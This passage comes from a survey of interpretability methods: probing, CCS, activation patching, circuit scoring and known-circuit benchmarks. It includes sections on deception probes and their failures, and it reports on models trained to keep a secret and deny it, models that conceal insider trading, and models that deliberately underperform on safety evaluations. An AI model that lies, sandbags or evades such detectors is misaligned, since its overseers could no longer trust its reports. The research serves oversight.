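The comparison was hard to turn into a reliable test. When Braun simulated activations with no contamination, a test based on the size of the probe's advantage had a false positive rate between 0.03 and 0.99, depending on the number of control examples. Braun then based the test on how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. This version subtracts an estimate of the changes that surface differences alone would cause, then compares the remainder with results from shuffled labels. In simulations, it kept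 false positives at the intended rate.

It worked less well on real models from the Pythia family. The correction was clearly necessary, since on one split by date the accuracy attributable to surface differences varied by up to 29.1 points across layers. But when Braun re-estimated the correction on new random splits, the estimates varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled-label results. Accounting for this extra variation raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The test therefore found no contamination, even in the deliberately contaminated models.

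Comparing a probe with a baseline that uses only surface cues can mislead in both directions. The probe may outperform the baseline only because it uses a surface cue that the baseline misses. If they perform equally well, the result doesn't support the probe's name, but the probe may still be tracking the intended property, since that property and the surface cues can coincide in the dataset.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

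A probe trained on statements that people have labeled true or false learns what people think is true, which may differ from what the model "believes". Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

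CCS takes a set of yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). It runs both versions through the model and collects the activations. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. Finally, it trains a linear probe p, with a sigmoid as before, to minimize

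L_CCS = (1/n) Σ { [p(xᵢ⁺) − (1 − p(xᵢ⁻))]² + min[p(xᵢ⁺), p(xᵢ⁻)]² }.

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by always answering 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Two answers of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and checks whether the result exceeds 0.5. The loss does not determine which side of 0.5 means "yes", so Burns and colleagues scored both options and kept the better one.

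CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across five models and ten datasets. The models' own calibrated answers were correct 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to have found information in the model that the model's answers did not reflect.

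Burns and colleagues had argued that few other features would be as consistent as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-no property of the questions is just as consistent. Take any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and set

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

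The first term of the loss becomes [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0. In the second term, one of the two probabilities is always 0, so the minimum is 0. The loss is as low as it can be, and the probe's answer to every question is h(q).

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS had previously identified whether a review was positive, but its accuracy fell to chance. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

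A more realistic version added a sentence saying that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies but gave correct answers on other topics. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering, two standard methods that look for the most prominent pattern in the activations, stayed accurate in this case, although both had followed the random words and Alice's stated opinion in the earlier experiments.

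CCS generally agreed with principal component analysis more often than their accuracies would predict, even though principal component analysis ignores consistency. This suggests that the consistency loss contributes little and that CCS mostly finds whatever is prominent. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a statement, which is the final word, and relies on the unstated assumption that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

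Farquhar and colleagues doubt one possible defense of CCS, that only a few features in a model resemble truth and researchers could therefore list them and pick out the right one. Their reason is that representing the beliefs of many different people and groups would help a model predict internet text. Even "Alice's opinion" may be the wrong name for what their probes found. They acknowledge that the probes might only have checked whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matched the one at the end of the prompt.

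### Probes for deception

Deception probes are again trained with labels. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published a well-known set in 2025. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B to be honest or deceptive and trained linear probes on the difference in its activations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the Apollo team tested the probes on situations unlike the training data, in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations.

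A published deception probe was reported to catch at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this headline result only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The probe averages its scores over a whole response, but the code set the alarm threshold using the scores of individual tokens. With the threshold set as described in the original paper, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses. The threshold in the code must therefore have been too low, which would also have pushed the false-alarm rate above 1%.

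A probe's false-alarm rate also depends on which responses are used to measure it. The replication used ordinary answers to everyday instructions, which have little to do with deception. A probe that detected any talk of secrets or pressure could have a low false-alarm rate on these answers even if it couldn't distinguish honest from dishonest answers in the same situation.

*Liars' Bench*, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, tests detectors on a wider range of lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, according to a summary in *Literature Review*, and varies both what the lie is about and why the model tells it. Cooney and colleagues report that Apollo-type probes performed close to chance in many of its settings. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a lie-detection contest, held in July 2026, whose leaderboard was inspired by the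 benchmark.

It is hard to know whether such results show a failure of the probes or of the labels. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai (who had also worked on the Apollo probe) and Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that clear examples of strategic deception are missing. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several of their reasons. Some deceptive behavior may be a reflex that misleads without any plan to, as a stick insect's appearance misleads predators. A model playing a role may represent what its character would say and not that it is lying. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so contradictory answers to two prompts might both be sincere.

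Hopkins and colleagues ran into this problem. They asked models a question neutrally, then again under pressure, and treated contradictory answers as a possible lie. About a quarter of their labels changed when another model reviewed the cases with full information.

Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. As Cooney and colleagues point out, test sets can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect, and these may be easier to detect than the lies that matter.

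### How deception probes generalize

Cooney and colleagues tried to build a test with better evidence of belief. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a secret, reason about it in their visible chain of thought and deny it in their answers. One version assumes the user is female. It chooses feminine forms when it translates a sentence into French for the user, but says it has no information about the user's gender when asked. The team kept only examples in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked that some of the models acted on it in unfamiliar tasks.

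The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, on which guessing scores 0.5. The Apollo-type probe had a median score of 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but scored 0.52 on models trained to lie. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?", scored 0.81 on the instructed models and 0.65 on the trained ones. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the team had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the lying model's belief.

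The new probe still worked when the team merely instructed a model to keep the gender secret, so its decline probably had to do with the model's training. The Apollo-type probe was near chance in that case too, which suggests that it could never detect this kind of lie and that its name was broader than its training data justified.

Hopkins and colleagues found a similar pattern in detectors that were not probes. They fine-tuned language models to judge whether they had lied, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half. The AUROC was 0.95 on familiar types and 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. Training on false claims of being unable to handle ASCII art transferred to deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Surface similarity between lies predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories did.

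Prompted lies do not seem to get harder to detect as models become more capable. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and all four performed better on more capable models. They did not measure this trend for models trained to lie.

### What a failed probe shows

A linear probe can have low accuracy on a property that the model does represent, because the information is in a nonlinear form or at another layer or token. Too few examples or wrong labels can also lower its accuracy. Belinkov documents that early probing researchers often took low accuracy to mean that a model does not represent the property.

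Context cannot reduce the information available about a word, so the true gain G can never be negative. Yet Pimentel and colleagues measured a gain of −4.2% for Turkish parts of speech. The probe caused this error because it had too little training data to make full use of the richer activations. A probe's score gives only a lower bound on the information present, so a low score does not show that the information is absent.

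A probe can classify poorly only because its threshold is badly placed. On the trained liars, the Apollo-type probe's balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to chance, but its AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, was 0.75. The probe still tended to give lies higher scores than honest answers, but a threshold set on everyday responses no longer separated the two.

A negative result is more informative if the researchers first show that the probe can find the property where they know it exists. In simulations, Braun's test had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of one to two accuracy points between the model's input and its most informative layer. That would have made a negative result on real models fairly strong evidence against an effect of that size. However, the test came out negative even on models known to be contaminated, so its negative results elsewhere are weak evidence that an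 effect is absent. Braun leaves open whether models have a direction for familiar text.

This limits what deception probes can contribute to safety. An alarm can be useful even if the probe detects something only related to lying, because it shows people where to look. But a developer who wants to claim with 95% confidence that a model has no hidden goal must rely on the absence of an alarm. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors are far from supporting such claims.

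## Whether the model uses what the method found

A probe can correctly detect a property that plays no part in the model's output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a restricted training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks choose the answer. The researchers then tested whether a probe could tell past from present tense in other sentences, where guessing would score 50%. For one network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on an equally large set with mixed tenses.

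Much of this information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the same kind of network started with random vectors, probe accuracy was only 61 to 64%, but it was again about the same whether or not tense could help with the task. In an artificial version of the task, the networks had to classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the team inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe detected the "c" well above chance, although it carried no information about the answer.

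To test whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it from the activations and check whether the model performs worse, or replace its value with the one from another input and check whether the output changes to match. Either result supports only a limited claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If editing a layer changes how often the model refuses, the edit affects refusal under the tested conditions. This does not show that the layer contains the only refusal mechanism, or that the edit would work on new kinds of prompt.

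### Removing a property

Removing a direction means subtracting an activation's component along it. For a direction w of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (w · h)w.

Afterwards, w · h′ = 0, so a probe that relies on w can no longer detect the property. Other directions may still carry it, so Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) repeated the step in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained linear classifiers to predict the property, removed the directions these used, and trained new classifiers on what remained, until the classifiers did hardly better than always choosing the most common answer. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then had BERT predict words from the edited activations.

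In an experiment by Elazar and colleagues, BERT's input included the words it had to predict, and it predicted 94% of them correctly. When they removed information about coarse part-of-speech tags from its activations, accuracy fell to 61.9%. Removing information about where phrases start barely changed accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after), even though a probe had identified phrase starts with 85.1% accuracy, and always giving the more common answer would have scored only 59.3%. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much accuracy dropped after removal, with a rank correlation of about 0.09. The edit affected only the activations that BERT's output layer receives, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as they suggest.

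Any large edit can damage a model, whatever it removes, so the team also tested removing the same number of random directions. For coarse tags, INLP removed 264 directions, and removing 264 random ones lowered accuracy only to 89.7%. Another control gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output layer, which should restore accuracy if the edit removed only the intended property. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for fine-grained part-of-speech tags, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations. For grammatical relations, INLP had removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which also removed other information.

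Later methods remove much less. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the average activation of that class and the average of all the others. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that provably removes everything a linear probe could use. The paper also reports that 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left parts of speech readable. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated Elazar and colleagues' experiment with all three methods. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy in percent after each method is applied, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in parentheses. The unedited model's accuracy was 94.1%.

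| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random removal lowered accuracy more than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the large drops for those two aren't evidence that BERT uses them. With the other two methods, targeted removal always lowered accuracy more than random removal, and restoring the labels brought accuracy back to about 97%. BERT does seem to use these properties, but far less than the INLP results implied. Removing fine part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy by 23 to 29 points with the other two methods, compared with 80 points with INLP.

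### Why removing one direction is not enough

As a shortcut, many studies remove only the direction that their probe found. They treat a large drop in the model's performance as evidence that the model depends on the property, and no drop as evidence that it does not. Both conclusions assume that the property is gone after the removal. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tests this assumption by training a new probe on the edited activations.

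Jiang tested small networks of several designs on three tasks: tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones (parity), combining a series of permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After the removal, retrained probes came within 0.02 of the original probe accuracy in 58 of 60 trained networks. For the bracket task in a transformer, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after. For parity in Mamba, a design that updates a running state instead of using attention, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988.

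Removing the direction a probe uses may not remove the property it detects, so the effect on performance doesn't show whether the model depends on that property. Suppose a model stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first number. Removing that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. Performance collapses if the model's later layers use the first number, and stays the same if they use the second.

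Jiang then used INLP to remove many directions and measured the damage as

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance),

which is 0 if the model is unharmed and 1 if it is reduced to guessing. On parity and permutations, removing one direction had cost at most 4.9%. Removing the larger set cost between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and network design, while equally many random directions cost at most 0.039. The results for one direction had made the property look irrelevant when the networks depended on it heavily.

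On brackets, INLP reached its limit of 100 directions in a space of only 128, and removing even 100 random directions lowered the transformer's score by 0.586. A comparison at 32 directions is more informative. Removing the probe's directions lowered the score by 0.829, compared with 0.038 for random ones.

The larger removals did not always meet Jiang's own condition either. In one type of recurrent network, the LSTM, a new probe still read parity with 86% accuracy after 100 directions were removed, yet the network had lost 0.965 of its relative accuracy. This loss shows that the network depended on those directions, but removing them did not remove parity. In the pretrained models Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, removing 256 directions lowered performance on parity by 0.71 and 0.89, but a new probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. In one network, parity became unreadable after 23 directions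 were removed, but performance did not change. That network may have stored parity in a nonlinear form, which INLP cannot remove.

Retraining the probe after a removal takes little work and reveals when the removal has failed. It can also show that the layer where a probe is most accurate is not necessarily the most important one. On the bracket task, a probe on Pythia-160M was most accurate at layer 11 (98.8%), but removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7, a drop of 30.2 points.

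### Complete and selective edits

An edit should change the intended property completely and leave everything else unchanged. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures how well an edit does both, using probes that were not used to make the edit. In its example of grammatical agreement, "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", BERT should assign a higher probability to "locks" than to "lock" because "boy" is singular. An edit that makes the subject plural should reverse this order without changing what the activation contains about "keys".

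For such an edit, completeness is

C = 1 − δ(prediction after the edit, intended prediction),

where δ is the distance between two probability distributions. With two possible values, it is simply the difference in the probability of one of them. If the separate probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after the edit, C is 0.9. When the edit is supposed to remove grammatical number altogether, the intended prediction is 50–50, and the distance is doubled to keep C between 0 and 1. A remaining probability of 0.9 for "singular" then gives C = 0.2.

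Selectivity S measures how little the probe's prediction for the other noun changes, again on a scale from 0 to 1. (This is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which compares real labels with random ones.) Reliability is the harmonic mean, R = 2CS / (C + S), so an edit that does nothing cannot score well merely by being selective. At their most reliable settings in BERT's last layer, four of the methods scored as follows:

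| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Changes the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger settings generally made the edits more complete but less selective. No method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear changes did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in the last three layers.

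AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves the activation to the opposite side of the boundary instead of removing the direction. Canby and colleagues suggest that AlterRep scores better because a changed value corresponds to a possible sentence, such as one with "boys" instead of "boy", while no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. The separate probes used for scoring never saw activations without number in training, so part of the low score for removal may come from probe error. Researchers still use these scores to compare new methods. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies them to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M.

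### Activation patching

Patching avoids part of this problem because it inserts an activation that the model really computed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that component's activation with the saved one.
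3. Check whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris.

If it does, the component probably carries information about the landmark or its location. Researchers can also patch a single direction v within the component. If a is the saved activation and b the one to be edited, the result is

b′ = b + (v · a − v · b)v.

The edited activation has a's value along v and b's values in every other direction. This makes the result more specific, but the model might never compute such an activation by itself.

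Suppose a component has two numbers. The first is 1 if a property is present and −1 if it is absent, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second always equals 0, but the output depends on it. The property therefore has no influence on the output through this component. Now patch from a = (1, 0) into b = (−1, 0) along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

v · a = 1/√2 and v · b = −1/√2, so v · a − v · b = √2

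b′ = (−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second number has gone from 0 to 1, so the output changes. This happens because patching along the diagonal turns a difference in the first number, which the model doesn't use, into a change in the second, which never varies in normal operation. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the diagonal represents the property and that the model uses it. Patching the whole component gives (1, 0), which leaves the output unchanged. Patching along either axis alone also leaves it unchanged.

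Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that some of the model's components encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later components use this information to choose the other name. The team looked for this information in the MLP of layer 8 (counting from 0), which the earlier work had not found to be important. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. This one computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions cannot affect anything that follows.

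They used distributed alignment search, which learns the direction that, when patched, most changes the output in the desired way. They measured how much the patch reduced the difference between the model's logits for the two names (the scores it converts to probabilities). At 100%, the two logits are equal on average. Patching the learned direction in the MLP removed 46.7% of the difference, but patching the whole MLP made the difference 8% larger. When they removed the part of the direction that later layers cannot read, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the difference, and still removed 127.5% after they took out its unread part.

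### A dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the search method, object to calling such results illusions. They argue that a network's activations will naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that finding a direction that partly overlaps with them is a discovery about the network's geometry.

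Wu and colleagues also argue that the test can reject a genuine direction. Their example is a toy network from the original paper that turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. Both sides treat the third number as genuinely carrying the input. Wu and colleagues split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the full direction gives an output of 5. Patching along only the part that affects the output gives 1.8, so 80% of the effect disappears and the genuine direction fails the test.

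This result depends on not rescaling the direction. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Once it is rescaled to length 1, the patch gives an output of 5 and the genuine direction passes. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. The supposedly illusory direction also passes after rescaling, so this toy example cannot settle whether the test works.

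Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The patch in GPT-2's MLP changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases. Under the measure Makelov and colleagues use, a shift in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about half the difference, although the model's answer would stay the same. They defend the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, and three contributions of this size would be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticize a separate experiment on factual recall, which trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may only be able to produce that one answer.

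The two groups agree on much of the evidence about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues ran the test, patching a direction in the residual stream after the eighth layer produced the expected answer about 70% of the time, and patching one in the MLP did so 4% of the time. Whatever the MLP result is called, it would mislead a researcher who looked only at how far the patch shifted the scores. Patching the whole component, removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore, and testing on new prompts would each have raised doubts. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the absence of such dormant pathways among the assumptions that patching studies make but rarely state.

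### Scoring a circuit

A circuit is a claim about many components at once. The best-known example in a language model covers how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attributes most of this behavior to 26 attention heads, components that move information from one token position to another. Some heads detect that a name is repeated, others steer attention away from that name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The whole model gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

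To test the circuit, the team kept its heads intact and replaced the outputs of all others with averages. Let M be the full set of heads, C the circuit, and F(X) the average logit difference when only the heads in X are intact. A\B means the heads in A that are not in B. The three criteria can then be written as scores:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The circuit alone should do the task about as well as the whole model.
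- **Completeness:** |F(M\K) − F(C\K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit. The circuit and the model should respond in the same way when both lose the same heads.
- **Minimality:** For every head v in the circuit, there should be some subset K for which |F(C\K) − F(C\(K ∪ {v}))| is large. Every head should matter in at least some situation.

Completeness tests catch errors that faithfulness tests miss. If two heads can each do a job and the circuit contains only one of them, the circuit performs well by itself. But when researchers remove that head from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails while the model still works, because it has the other head. Researchers can't test every subset of the circuit's heads, so they search for subsets whose removal produces a large difference between the circuit and the model. Wang and colleagues' circuit did better than a simpler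 faithful one but failed their hardest tests.

The scores also depend on how researchers ablate the other components. They can replace an activation with zeros, random noise, an average or the activation from another prompt. Zero is an arbitrary value that later components may never receive in normal use, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. An average keeps whatever is constant across the prompts it comes from. Every original sentence repeated a name, so an average over those sentences would have kept the information that a name was repeated, and a circuit would have needed fewer components for detecting repetition to get the same score. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

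*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists five further choices. Researchers decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or individual connections, and whether to do so at all token positions. They also decide whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to edit the circuit itself or everything outside it. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole attention heads.

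Miller and colleagues found that small, reasonable-looking changes of this kind often led to significantly different scores for this circuit and others. They conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit, because the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. A score reported without its ablation method is therefore hard to interpret, and scores cannot be used to rank circuits that were tested in different ways.

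Faithfulness scores also depend on the choice of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2, each containing 5% of the model's connections. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. The score of 0.07 is so low that the circuit explains even the two-person sentences poorly.

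In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Claudia Shi and colleagues turned similar criteria into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behavior, whether the behavior is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Of the six published circuits they tested, those that researchers had built into a model by hand met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. This suggests that the tests can identify a real circuit, and that the discovered ones are at best approximations. Even when one circuit passes, others might pass too.

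### When other components compensate

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads that normally copy the name to the output, backup heads that hardly copy names otherwise began copying it. The drop in performance after an ablation is therefore the component's contribution minus whatever the rest of the model makes up for. A researcher who saw only a small drop might wrongly conclude that the model had not used the original heads.

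Redundancy can have the same effect even if no component changes its behavior. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 still did the task well after they knocked out any single MLP except the first, but could no longer do it after they knocked out all the later MLPs together. Using patching, Wu and colleagues similarly found that no single head in the eighth layer carried enough information about the position of the repeated name to change the model's answer. Patching the two most important heads together succeeded in less than 20% of cases.

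Testing components in groups helps, but there are too many possible groups to test them all. Researchers can also prevent the rest of the model from responding to a change in one component. Wang and colleagues' path patching changes what a head sends directly to the output, or to another chosen component, and keeps the other heads from passing the change on. This measures the head's direct contribution in normal operation. An ordinary ablation measures how well the model performs without the head, which matters more to someone who wants to disable a behavior.

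### What attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, trace a model's computation on a single prompt through features instead of whole heads. Researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLPs that computes their outputs from sparse features. The graph shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Error nodes contain whatever the features fail to reproduce, which keeps the totals correct. The share of influence that passes through these nodes directly measures how much of the computation remains unexplained.

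The error nodes account for a substantial share of the model's computation. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) reports that a small model with its MLPs fully replaced predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why the attention heads attended to those tokens. To check a graph, the researchers suppress or strengthen a feature in the original model and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. These checks can confirm the connections in a graph but can't identify the computation that the error nodes stand for. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reports that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

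## Testing methods on models whose secrets are known

Researchers who disagree about a mechanism often cannot tell who is right. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results incomparable. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a system whose workings they know, or training a model to have a particular secret, and checking whether a method recovers what they already know. This is a positive control, the counterpart of running a method where there is nothing to find.

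### Neuroscience methods on a microchip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers know what every part of this chip does, and a simulator gives the state of each of its 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated starting up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviors".

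Jonas and Kording first disabled the transistors one at a time, as in a brain lesion study, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 186 transistors each stopped only one game. These carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be wrong to conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors. The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game needed in order to start, but not what those transistors do, and an ablation in a language model can mislead in the same way.

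The other methods also returned a mixture of truth and artifact:

- **Tuning curves:** The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. The five that Jonas and Kording present were not directly involved in setting it.
- **Clustering by wiring:** The analysis found several types of transistor, although the chip physically has only one.
- **Granger causality:** This method tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. For Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction, and for Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.
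- **Dimensionality reduction:** Some of the main patterns of activity followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip computes.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip is not a brain, and that lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. But they see little reason to trust a method on a brain if it fails on a small chip they can observe completely. They judged the methods by comparing the results with what an engineering student knows, without calculating a score. Later benchmarks for neural networks tried to provide one.

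### Three kinds of known circuit

Researchers can be most certain of the algorithm a model uses when they write it themselves. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training. Each step of the program becomes an attention head or an MLP, and each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream. Researchers can then compare the circuit that a method finds with the known one. If the program uses ten connections and the method returns eight of them plus four others, it has found 80% of the circuit, but a third of the connections it returned are wrong.

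Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. Trained models tend to store many properties in overlapping directions, so a method may pass on a compiled model only because nothing overlaps there. A method designed for the activations that training produces may also fail on a compiled model for reasons that would not matter on a trained one.

InterpBench, by Rohan Gupta and colleagues (2024), is a compromise. Its networks learn by ordinary gradient descent, but the training forces them to implement a chosen program. The procedure patches one component's activation from one run into another and makes the same swap in the program. The network is penalized unless

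network output after the swap = program output after the swap.

A stricter rule requires that swapping the activations of components outside the intended circuit leave the output unchanged, so that those components cannot contribute to it. The resulting weights look more like those of a normal model, and the circuit is still known. But normal training does not push a model to confine a computation to a few components, so it is unclear how natural a model with an imposed algorithm is. Training a model naturally avoids this problem, but then researchers don't know which algorithm it learned.

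The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Aaron Mueller and colleagues (2025), mostly uses naturally trained models. It covers four tasks and five models, including an InterpBench network, and has two competitions. The first compares methods for finding the circuit behind a task. The best were attribution methods, which estimate the effect of ablating each connection, and methods that learn which connections to keep. The second compares methods for finding the part of an activation that holds a given variable. Distributed alignment search, the method in the dispute over patching illusions, did best, while SAE features did no better than the individual numbers in the activation.

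The second result counts seriously against SAEs, although the comparison favors distributed alignment search, which trains on the variable it has to find. The first competition is weak in a different way, because its faithfulness scores for natural models depend on the ablation method. The benchmark has to rely on these scores because researchers agree on the task but not on the true circuit.

### Auditing games

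A safety evaluator usually wants to know whether a model has a hidden tendency, not which connections it uses. Researchers therefore also test methods on model organisms, which are models they train to have a known hidden property. In an auditing game, one group trains such a model, and another group that doesn't know the property has to find it.

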